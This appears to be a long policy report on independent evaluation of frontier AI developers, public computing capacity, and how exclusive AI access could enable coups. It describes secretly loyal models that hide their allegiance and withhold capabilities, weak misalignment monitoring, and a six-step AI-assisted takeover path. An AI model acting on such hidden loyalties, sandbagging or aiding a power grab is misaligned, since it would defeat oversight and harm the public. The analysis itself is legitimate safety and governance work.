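Seeing a company's private evidence can also change a tester's view of its public claims. In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen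 examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check that judgment for themselves because the examples remain private.

### The September pledges

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Both companies' later steps also relate to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser commitment by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

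Anthropic first announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about safety.

OpenAI's relationship with outsiders became more difficult before the programme began. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They feared that the firings would make colleagues afraid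 to work with outside experts, and that OpenAI might use the firings to justify limiting auditors' access. The letter gives only their side. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more generally that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table is based on Transluce's announcement and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

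| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, talks with researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
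| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, their full written reasoning, selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |

This is much more access than outside testers usually got before, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that developers grant evaluators' requests by default and give them a specific reason for any refusal.

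Access to people is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Those terms would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

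Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Unlike the others, Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It may make models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

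### Apollo's complaint

Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public within three weeks. Apollo had planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that tough tests did not bring out such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

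Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence a decision during talks. His answer allows for wider access later. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo cannot test at least one of the four claims, because records of one part of training don't show what models did when employees used them. Nightingale also judged the offered access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

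OpenAI's announcement had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Because "selected" didn't specify a number, Apollo could expect several models while OpenAI kept the right to choose very few. An agreement that listed the models and records by name would have exposed the disagreement before Apollo's team moved in.

The public learned of the dispute from Apollo. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. Without that right, Apollo might have had to publish a narrow report that readers could easily mistake for a broad one.

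### Who controls publication

In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days later.

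Neither company gives evaluators complete freedom. Krywko reports that Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, since the job is to see what the public can't. Transluce can at least say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

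Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model deceives people far more often than any released one, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report, but it could not tell the public. This restriction matters more than any single redaction to anyone comparing internal models with public ones.

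Apollo faces a different restriction. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable protection against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI withhold a true and damaging account by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other evidence. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

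Companies can also control when testers publish their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix problems before publication among OpenAI's principles. Security researchers commonly give software makers such a period, often 90 days. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that a company broke its own safety rules, because publishing such a finding doesn't help an attacker.

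### How good the developers' reasons are

According to Reuters, the companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Evaluators who work on site are bound to see more than those who work remotely, some of it by accident. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but list ways to reduce the risk, such as vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take off the premises. They also argue that working on site can be safer than remote access, because sensitive material never has to leave the developer's systems. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers all host inspectors, but those inspectors have a legal right to enter, whereas AI evaluators depend on a contract with the company they are inspecting.

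The fear that evaluators will carry knowledge between companies is reasonable, but developers already run the same risk with their own employees. Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at two developers at once. If it applied only to individuals, it would do little harm, because METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, the public would lose testers who can compare the two companies. Long waiting periods between jobs would also shrink a small pool of experts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team.

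Security is the strongest reason to keep some findings private. Publishing exactly how to get past a developer's monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that later trains on the report. Evaluators can usually report that a weakness exists, and how serious it is, without explaining how to exploit it.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety information. Anthropic lists computing power and training information among the things it considers commercially sensitive. But an evaluator confirming that a company is slowing down needs to know how much computing power the company is using and for what. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. One workable compromise is for evaluators to publish their conclusions and show the figures only to an oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow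 right to redact, and would require evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and say when a redaction affects their conclusions.

Reuters also mentions a proposal for company employees to watch evaluators at work. An observer could stop someone from copying a file, but could also keep an employee from speaking honestly in an interview. It would make sense to use observers when evaluators work with sensitive systems, but not in interviews.

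### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who come into its offices, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These checks are normal for anyone handling secrets, but a developer could use them to keep out a known critic.

Outside testers can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a report that scared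 customers away from Claude could hurt its other business. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Working unpaid removes one pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement for the fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

People who share an office may also grow reluctant to criticise each other. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Rotating evaluators would help them stay independent, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

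Laws have started to require outside checks. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315, an Illinois law that makes large frontier developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. A developer cannot cancel the audit after a bad report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year.

### Testers whom nobody invited

None of these agreements protects a researcher who opens an account and starts looking for faults. To test a safeguard, the researcher often has to ask for something the developer's terms forbid. This can look just like misuse, and the developer may close the account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Researchers may also fear being sued, either for breaking the terms of service or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

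In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Southen and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they follow the rules for reporting flaws. Because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet testers in advance, or that developers could explain each suspension and allow an appeal. They argued that companies' own access programmes were no substitute, partly because those programmes are not independent of the companies' interests.

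An honest developer gives up very little by promising not to sue. Protecting testers' accounts is harder, since a tester who wins an appeal may still have lost weeks of work. Vetting testers avoids that delay, but it favours people at well-known institutions over independent researchers such as Southen.

The response was limited. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from a ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from the platforms' control over access rather than the ban. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but that policy does not stop a company from suing,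 and a test for political bias might not count as security research. Researchers can avoid these risks by testing an open-weight model on their own machines, but the results may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

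## What universities and public bodies can do for themselves

Public capability is the ability of universities, regulators and governments to build, run and judge advanced AI without a company's permission. Testing an open-weight model on a university's own machines is a modest example. Public bodies can already run strong models and judge many of them, but building a frontier model costs far more than they can now afford.

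### The computing divide

Until about 2012, AI researchers in companies and universities mostly used the same ordinary processors. That year, the winners of an image-recognition contest showed how much training on graphics processors (GPUs) could improve a model, and computing power began to matter much more. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used this unexpected change to measure who gained. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, using the non-AI conferences to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published without the change.

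Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. So there is also a divide between rich and poor universities. Computing power explains only part of it, since firms also had private data and hired professors away.

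The change was larger for models than for papers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at the quarter of notable models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2025, universities made almost no notable models of any size, according to Stanford HAI's count.

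*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Research spending is also concentrating in the richest American computing departments. In the latest year of data, it rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile and hardly changed at the 25th.

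More chips do not guarantee more influential research. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The 20% of papers that used the most GPU power accounted for 84–90% of the total power but only 27–32% of the citations. Ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. But the study covers only published papers that reported their hardware, so it can't show what research universities couldn't afford to start.

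### Which research it blocks

With four GPUs, a researcher can study small models, try new training methods and fine-tune a mid-sized open-weight model. A trillion-parameter model can run on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, because its parameters take up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each.

Training a large model from scratch is much harder. Apertus, a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million GPU-hours to train. Four of the same GPUs would need about 170 years.

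Marciniak similarly writes that groups without industrial-scale computing can study efficient methods, small models and applications, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. If a developer announces that a new training method makes its largest model more honest, a university can try the method on a small model, but the result may not hold for a large one. More chips alone would not solve this, because developers also keep their methods secret. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code.

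Many academics have turned to models that companies give away. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers about Google's open BERT models more than tripled at one leading conference between 2019 and 2021. Researchers can work with real systems this way, but companies partly determine what universities study by choosing which models to release.

Companies also offer researchers free accounts and credits for their closed models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace in one such programme and asked the university whether supervised students could use it. Eighteen days later, the university had sent only an automatic ticket. One slow request is weak evidence about other universities, but it shows that researchers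 may need their university's permission as well as the developer's.

Free access can also change without notice. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a 2026 Anthropic policy under which Claude's answers could silently get worse if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. While it applied, a scientist doing legitimate work on model training could have mistaken the restriction for a weakness in the model.

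### What governments have paid for

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers to computers, data and models that public bodies and companies already have. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award pays for management and coordination, not for research or new machines. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* noted that Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale version when the NSF announced the competition for the centre.

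The money for new machines comes from other budgets. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) describes Horizon, an NSF-funded supercomputer that also serves astronomers, physicists and earthquake scientists.

In Europe, a joint body called EuroHPC buys supercomputers with money from the EU and its member states. It sets up "AI factories" around these machines to give researchers, start-ups and small firms computing time and technical help. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". It hopes for over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*), but only about €1 billion had been committed at the time (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

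The figures in the table are approximate. The chips in the British and German machines are about as fast as an H100, while Horizon's are about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

| Public effort | Money | AI chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | $35 million over five years, for operations only | Equal to 5,000 H100s in 2024, mostly shared with other sciences | About 900 teams and educators by mid-2026 |
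| Horizon, United States | Over $400 million | 4,000, equal to 10,000 H100s | Academic scientists in many fields |
| JUPITER, EuroHPC's machine in Germany | €500 million | 24,000 | Researchers, start-ups and small firms |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion hoped for, about a third of it public | None yet | None yet |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million | 5,400 | Mainly researchers |
| Apertus, Switzerland | No separate machine; trained on the national supercomputer, Alps | Up to 4,096 of Alps' 10,800 | Anyone who downloads it |

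Horizon, JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps together have the computing power of about 50,000 H100s, less than 1% of what the five largest frontier developers had at the end of 2025. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. If investors put up all the money, the entire gigafactory programme would cost slightly less than a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

Public computing resources don't automatically reach the universities that need them most. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

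### Beside one company's training run

A common rule of thumb gives the number of calculations needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The time this takes on a given machine is:

days = training operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × 86,400)

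Horizon has 4,000 chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is typical of a large training run, the chips could together do about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day.

| Model | Training operations | Days on the whole of Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 60 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,450 |

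The last two are outside estimates, because the companies have not published the figures. On these figures, America's flagship academic supercomputer could repeat the GPT-4 run in two months if it did no other work. Grok 4 would take it four years, and would take JUPITER about 20 months. Both models are already old, and a final run is only a small part of a developer's research computing, so a public body would need several times as much computing to work out how to train such a model.

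The NAIRR pilot offered even less computing power. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the pilot had allocated 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to AI projects by 2024. That is about 15% of the computation used to train GPT-4, and it was divided among many projects.

Anthropic spent about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so Horizon cost roughly as much as Anthropic spent in four days.

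### What a public model is good for

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. The final training run would have cost $12–18 million at $2 to $3 per chip per hour, a common rental price for the chips used.

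For that price Switzerland got a model roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3 from the year before. Apertus is far behind the best closed models and a poor substitute for Claude or ChatGPT on hard tasks. But researchers can trace what it learned back to particular documents, which almost no commercial model allows. The project also kept together a team that knows how to train a large model. Regulators and universities need people with that experience to judge what developers tell them.

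### Government testing institutes

The public bodies closest to the frontier are Britain's AISI, part of the government's technology department, and America's CAISI, part of the federal agency that sets technical standards. Both began in 2023 under the name "AI Safety Institute". Like the private testers who work inside developers' offices, they depend largely on what developers agree to show them.

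In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. AISI's access began with promises that leading developers made at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The two institutes have since tested several models together before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off.

Such access can help both sides. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. Combined with a known type of attack, the flaws let an intruder take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

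Neither institute could legally force a developer to hand over a model. In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given AISI models to test before release. If a developer refused, both institutes could still tell the public, buy access to its released models like any customer, and download any open-weight ones, as they did with GLM-5.2. None of these options would let them examine an internal model.

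Some governments can also put pressure on developers by threatening to shut down their models. After the June export-control letter took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models. A developer that refused to let CAISI test its models now would have to consider that precedent. But this is a crude way to get a model tested, and it works only for a government with power over the company. Britain has no comparable power over developers in California.

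Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law covers models on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only in-house. The AI Office also needs good enough staff and computers to use the access.

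### Objections to public spending

Public supercomputers become outdated quickly. When the NAIRR pilot began in January 2024, one supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of its computing capacity, and Summit was due to shut down that October. According to Allen and Taufer, the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months. If that continues, and a public machine takes two years to plan and build, the computing used in those training runs will grow about 28-fold between the machine's approval and its completion (2^(24/5) ≈ 28).

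This is a good argument against trying to match the frontier with a single large purchase, but a much weaker one against buying machines to run and test models, because small models keep getting better. Replacing machines regularly also helps, and the NSF has planned for this at the Texas centre.

Suppliers can also gain influence over the public bodies that buy from them or accept their gifts. NAIRR has more than 25 private-sector partners, according to the NSF, and GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. A researcher who depends on credits from one of these companies has a reason not to embarrass it. Lovén warns that a few favoured national suppliers have tended to gain influence over programmes like the EU's gigafactories. The gigafactories will also run on American chips.

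Owning the hardware reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A company can decline to renew a researcher's credits, while a machine that is already running would keep working even if Nvidia refused to sell Europe its next chip. Lovén adds that public computing does little good if it only gives people access to closed models, since whoever runs the programme then becomes the gatekeeper. One remedy is to require publicly funded computers to offer open-weight models. Officials would still decide who gets time on the machines, so researchers who want to criticise the government also need clear allocation rules.

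The last common objection is that public bodies would duplicate what companies already do better. Taxpayers have little reason to fund a weaker version of a chatbot that anyone can use for free. Several supporters of public computing accept this. Konwinski wants universities and companies to share a large research commons. He concedes that the commons could not match the biggest developers' budgets, but hopes it would explore ideas they overlook. Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies have little incentive to fund, such as independent scrutiny of large models, safety research, and models for neglected diseases or small languages. NAIRR avoids some duplication by linking existing computers.

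On present budgets, the case for public money is therefore strongest for the staff and computers needed to run and test the best available open-weight models. A few million dollars a year, which one leading developer spends in less than two hours, would make a real difference to a university or regulator that now has four GPUs per researcher.

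## Exclusive access as a route to unchecked power

People who cannot get the best AI usually have some way to respond. A firm can switch to another supplier, a university can study an open-weight model, and most users only have to wait a few months. Exclusive access, where only a small group can use certain AI capabilities, would remove these options. Some researchers fear that such a group could take over a government, because the people who would normally stop it no longer could.

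### Why AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes the danger of singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and rush them into service during a crisis before anyone has settled how they should treat an illegal order. Another danger is secret loyalty, where a model seems to serve its users but works for someone else. The head of an AI company could use loyal internal models to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which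 might later help run an army.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if armies and governments use little AI. A few people with much better AI than anyone else could use it to outmanoeuvre their opponents, get systems loyal to them adopted, or hide a system's loyalty too well for weaker tools to detect. Releasing a model widely would not always end exclusive access, because a secretly loyal model could withhold its full capabilities from everyone except whoever it is loyal to.

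Forethought is referring to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and cyberattack. No system was close to that level in April 2025. Models have since solved famous problems in mathematics and found software flaws that experts had missed, but there is no public evidence that any model can plan a seizure of power better than people can.

### From a lead to a loss of checks

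The argument about exclusive access has six steps:

1. One AI project gets far ahead. Rising costs may drive out its rivals, a government may merge the leading projects, or AI may start to automate AI research and speed up the leader most.
2. The project keeps its strongest models in-house, perhaps for good safety reasons.
3. Access narrows inside the project. AI replaces many of the researchers who used the models, and a few executives or officials exempt themselves from limits and monitoring.
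4. This group sets a huge AI workforce to work on political strategy, persuasion, weapons research or cyber operations, while its opponents have only weaker AI.
5. It uses that advantage to win political fights, to get loyal systems into the government and army, or to gain military force of its own.
6. Courts, legislators, soldiers and the public can no longer stop it, because it doesn't need their cooperation and they cannot enforce a refusal.

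The first three steps concern access, and developers already keep some models in-house. The evidence is much weaker for the last three, which concern power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts catastrophe also has to explain how the group's influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

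Davidson himself doubts that exclusive access would be enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said this was "a lot less clear" than for singular loyalty. He thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get loyal AI into the army. Without that, a group would have to design and build powerful weapons quickly in a few automated factories, which is possible only if the more extreme claims about superintelligence are true.

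### How long a lead would have to last

Nobody knows how large a lead such a group would need. A three-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled every six months, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the leader could also use its early wealth to buy scarce resources before others recognise their value. Forethought adds that the leader could sabotage its competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

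But in this example the rival still reaches the leader's present level in three months. Many steps towards power take longer than that, such as winning an election or getting an army to buy new weapons. Whether this extra time protects anyone depends on how good a model the defenders need. A court may need only a good model to find the flaw in a legal argument, but people defending a network may need one as good as the attacker's, and the leader will have improved by the time the rival reaches its present level.

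Current leads among public models look short, though internal models may be further ahead. Forethought believes a government that merged all the leading projects could gain a lead of many years. That makes a single national project more worrying in this respect than several competing companies.

### Whether soldiers, officials and staff would still resist

Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, but hardly any in mature democracies. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Few of them want to fight their own side, so they go along with whoever seems to be winning. A minority can succeed if everyone else believes it already has. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could therefore work if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90%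 did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

An AI company with brilliant strategic advice still commands no troops. Today's soldiers are human, and American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup, and gave two reasons: soldiers have to use the weapons, and governments buy from several manufacturers. Both protections would weaken if armies relied on autonomous weapons and one developer's AI designed most of them. Even then, Davidson thinks it might be very hard for one company to keep hidden control over all of an army's hundreds of different systems.

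An elected leader who removes checks one at a time is a more realistic danger. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now erode this way more often than through classic coups. Such a leader already has legal authority and may not need the army at first, so better political advice from AI could help a great deal. But it is unclear how good that advice will be, and Davidson expects AI to learn strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because a computer can quickly check a program but not a political plan. A more persuasive model would also help the leader little if it reached few voters, and opponents could use public models to prepare their own case.

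Companies and governments can also check each other. In June, the Commerce Department sent a letter that took Fable 5 offline the same evening, so a developer that tried to seize power could quickly lose its business. A president could use similar pressure to demand exclusive access. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer can resist such pressure, though not without harm to itself. The danger is greatest if one side controls the other or if their leaders cooperate.

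Staff are another obstacle, because a project that needs many people has to convince them that its aims are acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Insiders have already told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they would find it much harder to keep quiet about a plot. This protection weakens as AI takes over research, or if employees fear losing their jobs for talking to outsiders.

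A company that built a secret loyalty into a model would also have to hide the evidence for years, because someone with a better test could later find the loyalty in a stored copy. However, AuditBench showed that current tests for hidden behaviour are unreliable.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested another deterrent. He said a company that can train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that the model is also hiding aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company might trust its private tests, but agreed that executives who took this risk seriously would hesitate to train such a model.

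### What Mythos changed

Claude Mythos Preview made one part of this argument seem less remote to some people who write about coups. Forethought had suggested that a group with much better cyber skills than anyone else might disable or take over many autonomous weapons at once. With Mythos Preview's hacking skills, a small group might be able to cause disruption at a critical moment, which would once have required many experts.

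A secret flaw is also most valuable while only one party knows about it. This gives governments or plotters a reason to pressure or infiltrate the only company that can find such flaws, even if the company has no political ambitions.

Mythos provided only part of the route to unchecked power. No country is known to have an army made up mainly of autonomous weapons, so a hacker could not take one over. Anthropic also shared the model with defenders from the start, which reduced the danger of an attack. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November ended any exclusive access to that level of hacking ability, but it also gave the ability to people Anthropic would never have approved.

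### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with help from unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret.

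This is the closest public example of exclusive access. Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and state secrets, so if only one group could break it, that group might be able to read its opponents' plans. In July, by contrast, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was much less risky.

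There is a good reason for secrecy in the December case. If the companies published their methods, criminals could use them against everyone who had not yet switched to newer standards based on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The findings may also be far from a practical way to read anyone's messages. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes US agencies as saying that the findings pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

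Outsiders cannot check that reassurance. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't say which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. He also thinks NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA, which both collects intelligence and protects American systems.

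*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who say the NSA wants more control over AI-powered cryptography research. They say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering security clearances for the work and a "first look" at important findings. The agency did not respond to Reuters, which could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies do such research and who sees the results.

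A first look could help the NSA warn people who use a system with a security flaw, but it would also let the agency exploit the flaw before anyone else knew to fix it. Government policy would then have created a form of exclusive access, and the public would have no easy way to tell how the agency had used it.

However, a mathematical discovery is hard to keep exclusive. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports a concern that Chinese developers could catch up during the pause, and quotes Soghoian: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If American companies stop looking, a foreign government could be the only one to know about the next weakness.

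Users can also protect themselves without learning the secret, by moving to the newer standards. But if the weakness makes recorded messages readable, moving would not protect those someone had already recorded. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the findings against an opponent, so the case involves restricted access to a powerful capability but not the later steps towards unchecked power.

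### Slower routes to unchecked power

A small group could also gain control through the economy, without a coup, as Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes. Governments now have a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies provided most of a government's income, that reason would weaken, and the companies' owners could become rich enough to influence or bypass the government. Measured by share of world income, power is still widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter, and no company earns as much as 1%.

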